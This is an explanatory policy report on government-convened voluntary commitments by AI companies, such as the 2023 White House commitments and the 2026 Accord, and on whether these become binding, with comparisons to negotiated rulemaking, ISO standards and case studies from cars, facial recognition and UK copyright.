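# Government-convened agreements among AI companies and whether they become binding rules

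## What is a government-convened agreement, and what would make it binding?

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord). The companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised to keep safety controls on their most capable models, have outsiders audit those controls, and have a board committee oversee the work. No law required them to sign, and the text sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

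The Accord came out of a convened process, a negotiation in which a government asks companies to agree on common conduct without itself issuing a rule. Governments have used this method with AI companies repeatedly since July 2023, when the Biden administration announced promises from seven of them. Many of the talks are negotiation sprints, meant to finish in days, weeks or at most a few months. The talks usually produce voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that no law requires and that carry no penalty of their own. A binding standard, by contrast, is a requirement that a regulator, a court or a contracting party can enforce against a company.

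A government request can be voluntary even when it appears in an official document. On June 2, 2026, Trump issued an executive order asking AI developers to give the government early access to their models (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). An executive order directs the president's own agencies, so a company could refuse the request without breaking the law. Two months later, the White House called the leading companies to a meeting that ended in a new voluntary framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

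### Three slower procedures

Most US regulations come from notice-and-comment rulemaking. Congress passes a statute that gives a federal agency a task and the power to make rules for it. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, considers them, and publishes a final rule. A significant rule usually takes more than a year and can take several. The final rule has the force of law and binds every firm within its scope, including those that objected, until the agency withdraws it or a court strikes it down. An agency can make such rules only where Congress has given it the authority. A president needs no such authority to invite executives to a meeting, which partly explains why presidents find meetings appealing.

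In negotiated rulemaking, the affected parties bargain over a rule before the ordinary rulemaking procedure begins. It is the formal procedure most similar to a convened process. The US Congress (1990) gave it a statutory framework, which it amended in *The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1996*. Legislators had found that ordinary rulemaking discouraged the affected parties from talking to each other and pushed them toward litigation. Under the Act, an agency may first use a "convener", an impartial person who finds out which groups a rule would affect and whether they would negotiate in good faith. If the agency goes ahead, it must publish a notice listing the interests at stake, the proposed committee members and a target date for the draft rule. It must then allow at least 30 days for comments, during which anyone who expects to be significantly affected and believes that no proposed member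 represents them can apply for a seat.

The committee has at most 25 members unless the agency's head decides that it needs more, and at least one of them represents the agency. The agency's representative has the same rights as the other members but may not chair the meetings. A neutral facilitator chairs them and keeps the minutes. If the members agree on a draft, the agency must base its proposed rule on it as far as its legal obligations allow, then open the proposal to public comment as usual. Congress set no overall time limit. It hoped negotiation might shorten the path to a final rule, but the notice, seat applications, talks and comment period follow one another, so even a smooth case is likely to take many months. The committee's agreement has no legal force by itself. The final rule has the same force as any other regulation, and courts owe it no extra deference for having begun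 in a negotiation.

Formal standards bodies differ in that no government runs them. The best known is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies. Industry or another interested group asks for a standard through its national body. The experts who draft it come from companies, consumer associations, universities, NGOs and governments, according to *Developing Standards within ISO*, a guide from ANSI, the American member. A proposal needs a simple majority of the relevant committee's participating members, at least five of whom must nominate experts. A working group writes drafts, the committee comments on them, and then all of ISO's member bodies have three months to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favor it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A final two-month yes-or-no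 ballot follows, with the same thresholds. Committees can use tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from when the proposal is approved.

An ISO standard binds no one until a law or contract refers to it. European Union law makes this link by presuming that a company that follows a "harmonized" European standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, relies on such standards, and how late they are. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021 and formally accepted the European Commission's request for standards in May 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. By October 2025, the committee's standard on quality management had only reached public enquiry, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). *Lost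 in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 activities still under way in the committee's work program.

That delay is the best argument for sprints. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a three-year procedure will always regulate three-year-old models. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) accepts that formal standards-setting is too slow for AI, but holds that fast results earn credibility only if the design is transparent, validation is ongoing, and regulators and markets visibly adopt the outcome. A sprint saves much of its time by dropping the steps that provide these things. Nobody has to publish a notice or keep minutes, and an uninvited company has no right to apply for a seat. The convener in negotiated rulemaking is a neutral helper, but in a convened process it is the government itself, which wants a particular result and may be able to legislate if it does not get one.

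### A scale of legal force

The promises AI companies have signed differ too much in legal force to be sorted into just "voluntary" and "binding", so it helps to place each one on a six-step scale from weakest to strongest.

1. A press-release promise. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection would, among other things, share safety practices with one another. A company that stopped sharing would risk bad publicity and little else.
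2. A signed text with reporting. The Accord is an example, since the teams that run a company's safety controls and the auditors who check them must report to a committee of its board. The reports go to the company's own directors, so this is reporting of a modest kind.
3. A promise whose breach may count as deceiving consumers. Suppose a company tells its customers that an outside auditor examines every model before release, and no auditor does. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, whether or not any law required the audit.
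4. A contract or procurement term. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that bars the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company that wants to sell to the government has to meet the condition. One that does not can ignore it.
5. A code accepted as evidence of compliance with a law. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that stays out still has its duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it fulfills them.
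6. A statute or regulation. The AI Act itself applies to every company within its scope, whatever that company has or has not signed.

Press-release promises and signed texts are voluntary commitments, even when companies announce them at a ceremony with the president. Contract terms, statutes and regulations are binding standards. Under deception law, a regulator enforces the duty to be truthful, and so enforces the promised conduct only indirectly. A company that promised to hire auditors and no longer wants to can generally protect itself by announcing the change before customers rely on the promise. A code of practice gets its force from the law behind it, so if a legislature repealed that law, the code would again be only a signed text.

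A document's name is a poor guide to what kind of agreement it is. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI, among others, agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their new models before release, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The same month, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Both are called agreements, but whether the agency could enforce either one in court against a company depends on what each side promised and whether the document provides for any remedy.

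A promise can also become more binding after the companies have made it. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord's signatories included a passage saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the passage does not require anyone to do so.

### What "consensus" and "standard" mean in these texts

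Officials and companies often present the result of a convened process as a consensus. The word has a fairly exact meaning in formal rule-making. In negotiated rulemaking, it means the unanimous agreement of the interests represented on the committee, unless the committee chooses another definition. Mark Nottingham, an internet-standards engineer, has collected two looser definitions. Under OMB Circular A-119, the US government's policy on standards, consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, reached through a fair and open process that considers objections. Under EU law, it means the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. All three definitions depend on who is considered to have an interest in the matter, and the two looser ones also require that objections be considered.

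In a convened process, consensus means agreement among those the government invited. The framework of August 2026 came from a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. The government then kept the text private, and Nolan reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Even the invited companies may agree only on what none of them objects to. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* looked at what was left out of the commitments seven companies made in July 2023. Meta let the public download some of its most advanced models and most of the others were reluctant to do the same, so the commitments contained no rule on when to release a model openly. The companies promised only to release model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, "when intended", which a deliberate release seems unlikely to breach.

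"Standard" is also a loose word. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that an auditor needs concrete, measurable norms to assess a system against. Many texts that governments and AI companies call standards contain no such norms. Formal standards bodies do not always provide them either. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that standards meant to cover every use of AI at once can become too generic to guide practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write their own detailed scoring rubric before they could grade companies on their 2023 promises. They recommended that future commitments be more specific and that companies disclose, in a form outsiders can verify, how they meet them.

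The Accord's signatories have made the same promise twice, the second time with a deadline. In September 2026 they agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether their safety controls work. The text gave no date, so a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline makes the promise testable, and outsiders can check whether a company has kept it if the company names its auditor.

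However, the test covers only the hiring of auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A fuller version might require the auditor to publish, by a given day, whether the company had run a named set of tests on each model before release. Other parts of the December statement are even weaker. The companies will only "aim to" have a board committee meet by January 31, 2027, so a company whose committee never met could still say it had tried. They also committed to "minimum internal standards" for their controls by the same day, but the published text does not specify what those standards must contain.

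The new dates did not change the promise's legal force. If one of the six companies misses the December deadline, the breach will be clear, but the Accord gives no regulator or court the power to act on it. The AI Act, by contrast, is enforceable law, but while the harmonized standards remain unfinished, companies do not know exactly which measures satisfy some of its requirements, and the bodies that certify AI systems lack objective criteria for judging them.

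## When do companies reach agreement, and when do the talks fail?

Governments often seek agreement from companies before trying to legislate, partly for speed. The companies also know what their products can do and what a safeguard would cost, so an official who drafts a rule without them may demand something useless or impossible. Agreements can also be less confrontational and less costly for regulators than ordinary regulation, according to *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2017). Some governments seek agreements because they lack the votes to do anything else. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models agreements as weak tools that a government may use when political opposition makes a pollution tax infeasible.

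Much of the theory comes from environmental policy, where governments and industries have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements since the early 1990s. Companies' motives for signing those agreements apply fairly well to AI. A company may sign to prevent a law or, if a law is coming anyway, because it hopes legislators will copy what it already does. A promise can also reassure customers and the public. A company that plans to spend money on safety would like its competitors to have to do the same.

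### What a regulatory threat is worth

Economists have studied the wish to head off a law most closely. An influential model is from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm an agreement to cut pollution. If the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law that forces a cut, but nobody is sure that it will. This prospect is the regulatory threat. A firm that cares only about its costs accepts the agreement if

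cost of the agreement ≤ probability of a law × cost of complying with the law.

As a hypothetical example, suppose complying with the law would cost the firm 100, and the firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the law will pass. Refusing then has an expected cost of 40, so the firm will accept any package that costs up to 40. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, the firm will accept only a package that costs 10 or less, even if the regulator is just as persuasive and the pollution just as harmful.

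The regulator gains from a deal too, because the law might not pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law would require a cut of 10 units and that the cost of a cut is the square of its size, so that 5 units cost 25 and 10 units cost 100. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the regulator can expect an average cut of 4 units without a deal. The firm will pay up to 40 to avoid the law, which covers a cut of about 6.3 units. Any agreed cut between 4 and 6.3 units therefore leaves both sides better off. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, add that a deal spares the regulator the effort of getting a law passed. They also explain that the talks have to come before the legislation, because a firm already subject to the law would have no reason to sign.

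A companion paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, reports that with a single firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that a stronger threat generally produces a larger cut in pollution. In this model, a weak threat leads to a weak agreement rather than failed talks. To explain why talks fail, the model must include more than one firm, or parties who disagree about what will happen without a deal.

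The simple condition also leaves out goodwill. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, includes it in a model of a food company deciding whether to adopt safety measures before they are required. A company is likely to earn more goodwill from a voluntary measure than from obeying a law, and it may save money by choosing its own methods. If a law is certain, the company should therefore volunteer. If there is no threat and no subsidy, it volunteers only when the extra sales plus the reduction in expected losses from contamination cover the cost. In the invented example above, goodwill worth 15 would raise the most the firm would accept from 40 to 55, or from 10 to 25 when the threat is weak.

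Goodwill could explain why companies sign safety promises when a law looks unlikely. But the public mostly sees the promises, not what the companies do. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

Companies can also weaken the threat of legislation before the talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm may make a modest cut on its own initiative. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed, which weakens its threat in the negotiations. This early action leaves society worse off if the two sides then make an agreement, though it helps if legislation is the regulator's only tool. The result assumes that the regulator's effort affects the chance of a law. If effort affects only how strict the law is, early action does not change welfare.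 An AI company that publishes a frontier safety framework (its own policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached) could similarly weaken the threat of legislation, whether or not it intends to.

### Several companies at the table

AI companies usually negotiate in groups. Suppose that a law would cost each of three companies 100. Two of them put the chance of a law at 40%, while the third, which is better connected in the legislature, puts it at 10%. If all three must sign, the package can cost each company no more than 10, because that is what the third company expects to lose without an agreement. The other two would have accepted up to 40. Manzini and Mariotti (2002), in *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, call this the "toughest firm principle", meaning that the firm with the most aggressive attitude toward environmental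 control essentially determines the outcome.

A promise can also hurt one company much more than the others. A limit on open release would probably have hurt Meta more than any of the other companies that made promises to the White House in July 2023.

The other companies can go ahead without the reluctant one, but if their agreement prevents a law, that company benefits without doing its share, and the others may wonder why they should do theirs. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this free-rider problem with two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not do this voluntarily, both will pay a tax of $4 on every unit they emit. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

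| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both firms take part, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. But either could earn more by dropping out and leaving the other to cut all 4 units. The remaining firm would still make the full cut, because it would earn $84 that way and only $64 under the tax. The regulator gets the same reduction in both cases, but it costs more in total when one firm makes a deep cut than when two firms make shallow ones.

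A more ambitious target makes the agreement fragile. When Dawson and Segerson lower the target to 12 units, a firm that does all the work earns $36, the same as it would earn under the corresponding tax. It no longer gains anything by acting alone, so both firms may refuse.

An agreement can discourage free-riding by taking effect only if enough companies join. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, find that such a minimum can lead every firm to sign when signatories get more of the benefit than outsiders do. However, the firms in their model are identical, so none is more reluctant than the rest. Among real companies, if every company must join, the most reluctant one can again veto the agreement. A lower minimum avoids this but allows some free-riding. Backing the agreement with a law works better than either minimum because the law also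 covers companies that stay out, such as Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025.

### The European carmakers, 1998 to 2009

In June 1996 the EU's governments decided that new cars should emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometer by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, down from 186 grams in 1995. The European Commission wanted to achieve most of this reduction through an agreement with the industry. The European Parliament wanted binding limits, and in April 1997 it objected to the principle of an agreement. On June 29, 1998, at the Parliament's invitation, the Commission declared that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed.

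A month later the European Commission had a deal, which it published in *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). The European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised to cut average emissions from its members' new cars to 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. Eleven companies supported the promise, including Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat and BMW.

The carmakers' association, ACEA, put in writing what it expected in return. It assumed that the commitment, as long as carmakers honored it, would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or CO2 emissions. It also assumed that competitors outside the association would have to make equivalent efforts. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations then promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

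Unlike many AI promises, the commitment had a numerical target and a deadline, but it was weak in other ways. The target was collective, so a company could fall short and hope that the others would make up the difference. The official monitoring reports were not to mention individual companies' results, on the ground that doing so might distort competition. ACEA gave an estimated range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003 but said this was not a commitment "of any sort".

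The European Commission kept the threat of regulation in place after the deal. It said in its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress toward it, unless the causes were outside ACEA's control. It would judge progress in particular by the 2003 range.

That turned out to be a poor test. ACEA's average in 2003 was 162.5 grams, better than the range required, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010). A steady decline from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have reached about 158 by 2003, but ACEA had warned that progress would be slow at first and faster later. Instead, its average fell by less than 3 grams over the next three years. In 2008 it was 152.3 grams, more than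 12 above the target. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came much closer, with 142.6 and 141.8 grams in 2009.

In February 2007, the Commission announced in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (European Commission, 2007) that it would propose binding limits. Some legislators thought this was very late. Chris Davies, who was steering the subject through Parliament, asked in a debate that October why there was still no law about five years after the carmakers' failure had become evident (European Parliament, 2007). The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), adopted on April 23, 2009, set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer a target based on the weight of its cars and charged those that missed their targets a premium that grew with the size of the miss.

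The threat model explains the signing of this agreement well, but it explains what followed less well because it assumes that a firm that signs also complies. In practice, the same threat also has to make companies keep their word, and the Commission was slow to act on it. Nearly eleven years passed between the promise and the law, and nearly three more before any company could owe a premium. A carmaker that wanted to delay regulation may have benefited from signing even if it broke its promise.

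Average emissions fell by roughly 34 of the promised 46 grams, but it is hard to say how much of this the promise caused. Diesel cars, which emitted less CO2 on average, rose from 31% of new cars in 2000 to 51% in 2008, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced in 2008 to the impending law, record oil prices and new car taxes. The law's early effect is also hard to isolate. Average emissions from new cars in the EU fell by 5.1% in 2009, the largest relative drop since monitoring began, but there was also a financial crisis that year, and governments were paying people to scrap old cars.

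Defenders of voluntary agreements can reply that regulators learn what is feasible even from a broken one, and so write a better law. The carmakers' case gives this some support. The 2009 regulation kept the voluntary period's approach to which cars and which improvements to count, and its preamble says it builds on "a well-established process of measuring and monitoring" emissions. The Japanese and Korean results suggested that an average near 140 grams was attainable, though the recession helped, and Japanese cars were on average 70 kilograms lighter than ACEA's. The new law also replaced the collective target, which no individual manufacturer was responsible for missing, with a target for each manufacturer.

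But most of the measurements came from a monitoring scheme based on member states' registration data, which a binding decision set up in June 2000, rather than from the carmakers' goodwill. The Commission had wanted a system independent of the industry's own figures. Legislators could have ordered the same monitoring without any promise from the carmakers. The case therefore supports only a narrow version of the reply, that regulators can learn from a voluntary agreement if somebody independent measures the results. Learning this way also took a decade. AI safety promises rarely come with anything as easy to measure as grams per kilometer.

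### Facial recognition in the United States, 2014 to 2016

Companies in the US talks on facial recognition faced very little threat of legislation. In February 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and asked Congress to enact it. In the meantime, the Commerce Department was to bring companies and privacy advocates together to write codes of conduct. Congress did not enact the bill of rights, but the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration still opened talks on the commercial use of facial recognition in February 2014. Technology companies, trade associations, and consumer and civil liberties groups took part.

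In June 2015 nine of the privacy and consumer advocates walked out together, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Federation of America. They wanted companies to get people's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. When the industry would not accept this as a general rule, the advocates proposed requiring permission in an extreme case, where a company that someone has never heard of identifies that person by name on a public street. By their account, they could not get agreement even on that.

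The remaining participants finished a set of best-practice recommendations in June 2016. These encouraged companies to be open about their use of facial recognition, but did not make consent a general condition for identifying people. The threat model would predict recommendations about this limited, because a federal law was so unlikely that the companies could refuse the advocates' proposal and carry on as before.

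The model fits the advocates less easily because they had no compliance costs to weigh. Their main contribution to an agreement was credibility, which they could withhold by leaving. They also had a better alternative to a weak federal code. In 2008, years before the federal talks began, Illinois passed a law that required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces and allowed individuals to sue. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under that law.

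### AI and copyright in the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2024

The British talks are the most relevant of the three cases to AI, but the threat model fits them least well. The talks were about whether AI developers need permission, and normally a paid license, to train their models on copyrighted work. In March 2023 the government said that its Intellectual Property Office would produce a code of practice by the summer. It added that it might legislate if AI developers and rights holders could not agree or if companies did not adopt the code. The office convened a working group that included developers such as Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI, and rights holders such as the BBC and the Financial Times. In February 2024 the government announced that the group could not agree on an effective voluntary code.

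A likely reason the talks produced no agreement, despite an explicit threat to legislate, is that nobody knew which side a new law would hurt. In June 2022 the government had proposed letting anyone copy protected works for computer analysis, including for commercial purposes, but it dropped the plan early in 2023 after the creative industries objected. Developers could therefore hope that a new law would revive the exception, while rights holders could hope that it would confirm their right to payment.

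Suppose the developers will owe 100 in license fees if the law favors the rights holders, and nothing otherwise (the numbers are again invented). The rights holders think they have a 70% chance of winning and will not settle for less than 70. The developers think the rights holders' chance is only 30% and will not pay more than 30, so no figure satisfies both. A stronger threat to legislate would not help, because each side expects the legislation to favor it. The government might have done better to say what the law would contain if the talks failed.

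The UK government has since found it hard to decide how copyright should apply to AI training. In December 2024 a new government opened a consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred option would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners had opted out, and would have required developers to be more open about what they used. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the plan, and only 3% of those who answered the online questionnaire supported it. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers disclose their training material. The government resisted, and the bill became law in June 2025 without that duty. The Act required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI, and an assessment of the economic impact of the options, within nine months.

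The courts have not settled the question either. In November 2025 the High Court largely ruled for Stability AI in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. But during the trial Getty had dropped its main claim about training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. In the ministers' report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Three years after the promise of a code by the summer, Britain had neither a code nor a new law on training.

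## What did AI companies promise governments in 2023 and 2024?

On May 4, 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden joined briefly. Eleven weeks later, on July 21, Biden announced the White House's first agreement with leading AI companies, in which seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments (the 2023 commitments).

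### From the May meeting to the July announcement

At the May meeting, the executives promised only to keep talking with the administration, according to the White House (2023) summary. The summary lists three main subjects of discussion, all of which reappeared in the July text: how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate whether a system is safe, and how to protect it from attackers.

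Officials did not present the meeting as the start of a negotiation. On a press call the evening before, a reporter asked whether it would lead to a push for legislation. A senior official said the president had been clear that Congress needed to act, but announced no bill, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). The official also said that major AI companies had already agreed to let thousands of people test their models in public that August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention.

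Little is known about who drafted the commitments. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, with leading the policy effort that produced them. Aides told NBC News that Barack Obama helped prepare the companies to accept testing before release, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* calls the process "coordinated by the White House", and an Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), describes the administration as brokering the deal. Under either description, the first draft could have come from the government or the companies. The White House published the final text without earlier drafts or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell which company asked for which clause.

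If drafting began after the May meeting, it took at most eleven weeks. During that time, the companies asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity, and Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection joined the original four. Officials also consulted 20 other governments, including Japan, Britain, Kenya and Chile, according to the official fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

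Harris also met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders, but only in July, when the text was probably close to finished. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation. The political economist Victor Menaldo warned that established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. Both spoke to NPR for *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), which Michigan Public carried. In a negotiated rulemaking, the groups they were concerned about could at least have applied for a seat.

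Announcing the commitments, Biden called them "real" and "concrete" and said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them, but that legislation was also necessary. The commitments' preamble, copied in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

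The administration therefore stated its regulatory threat openly, but it did not control whether Congress would act on it. Members of Congress had recently introduced several AI bills, including some on biological risks and automated management of workers. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) judged that the commitments did not go nearly as far as those bills and could become an excuse to delay them. The commitments also added little to the companies' costs because, as the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out, the companies already tested their models before release. In Segerson and Miceli's model, even a weak threat of regulation is enough to get companies to accept commitments with such low costs.

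### The eight promises, and which of them anyone could test

A promise is testable if an outsider can tell whether a company has kept it from what the company publishes or what anyone can observe. Of the eight commitments, two are largely testable, four are partly testable and two are not.

| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What the text leaves open | Testable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
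| 1. Test models for dangerous behavior, with outside experts taking part | Whether the company describes such tests for each major release | How thorough the tests must be, and what result should stop a release | In part |
| 2. Work toward sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Whether the company has joined a forum for this | Whether it shares anything important there | In part |
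| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Very little without access to the company | How strong the protection must be | In part, by an auditor |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a bounty, contest or prize covers the company's AI systems | The size of the rewards | Largely |
| 5. Help users recognize AI-generated sound and images | Whether the output carries a mark and a detection tool exists | When the company must have a system ready | In part |
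| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | Whether each significant release has a report with the listed contents | Which dangerous findings the company may withhold | Largely |
| 7. Give priority to research on societal risks | Almost nothing | How much research, and on what | No |
| 8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Almost nothing | Nearly everything | No |

The fourth commitment is the easiest to test, because a company either offers rewards for reporting flaws in its AI systems or does not. The sixth is nearly as clear. Under it, each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. However, companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that this is "responsible", and each company decides what is responsible.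 In his remarks, Biden said that companies would make their test results public and did not mention this exception.

The first commitment concerns red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. The text lists subjects that deserve significant attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. But Ee and O'Brien noted that the text does not explain how the results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find that its model helps people build weapons, describe its testing procedure in a report, and release the model anyway without breaking this promise.

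In the commitment on model weights, companies promised an insider-threat program "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property". A company that protects all its intellectual property poorly could meet that standard. An auditor could check the more specific parts, such as whether access to the weights is limited to staff who need them for their work, but the text does not provide for an auditor.

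Companies can meet the information-sharing promise most easily by joining an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Outsiders can verify that a company is a member, but not whether it tells its competitors when it discovers a new way around its safeguards.

The promise to mark AI-generated content applies only to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. There is no deadline for developing one, so a company that works slowly can put off the duty to mark anything. The promise also covers only audio and visual material. The fact sheet described it more generally as letting users know when "content" is AI-generated, so a reader could easily have thought that the companies would mark text as well.

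In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They credited Meta with protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They argued that the wording gives no way to weigh one fact against the other. The eighth is even looser, and a company could satisfy it by supporting some research on cancer or climate change.

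Their scoring also gives a rough measure of how unclear the text is. Two of the researchers independently answered the 30 questions for 16 companies and initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. They used the same evidence rules and a rubric they refined as they went. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, though uneven documentation by the companies also contributed. Parties in a court case over the same text would probably disagree at least as often.

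The commitments omitted several disputed subjects. Axios listed transparency about training data, payment to the creators of copyrighted works, and the effect of AI on jobs.

### Which models the text covered, and for how long

In the July version, the promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover any model already on the market. The text listed OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier.

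"Current" could refer to July 2023 or to the moment of a model's release. On the first reading, the commitments cover any later model that beats GPT-4, which soon meant a great many models. On the second, they cover only a model that beats every competitor's. For example, a company whose best model scores 70 on some general test of ability might be about to release one that scores 85, while a competitor's model already scores 100. On the second reading, the company owes no tests or report for the new model, even though it is much more capable than the company's earlier ones.

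The White House changed this definition in September 2023, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI accepted the commitments. The new version covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, which would include the model that scores 85. The change was probably necessary, because most of the eight newcomers were unlikely ever to build the industry's most powerful model, so the model-specific promises in the July text might never have applied to them. OpenAI's published copy keeps the July wording, so it is unclear whether the first seven companies accepted the broader scope.

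Under either definition, a company would not have to report on a smaller or cheaper model that did not exceed its best one. Such models can still cause harm if many people use them.

The same promises suited some companies in the September group less well, because they mostly used models that others had built and had few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend separate commitments for each layer of the supply chain. Apple became the sixteenth company to accept the text in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features. The White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that Apple's signature helped to cement the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

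The companies set no end date, stating only that they "intend" to honor the commitments until governments regulate "substantially the same issues". They did not specify which governments' regulations count, so an American company might argue, for example, that Europe's AI Act has replaced its promises on testing and documentation of general-purpose models, which the Act covers. The clause also expresses an intention rather than an obligation, so it would not stop a company from withdrawing earlier.

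### The executive order that made some reporting compulsory

When the eight companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that the administration was preparing an executive order. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023.

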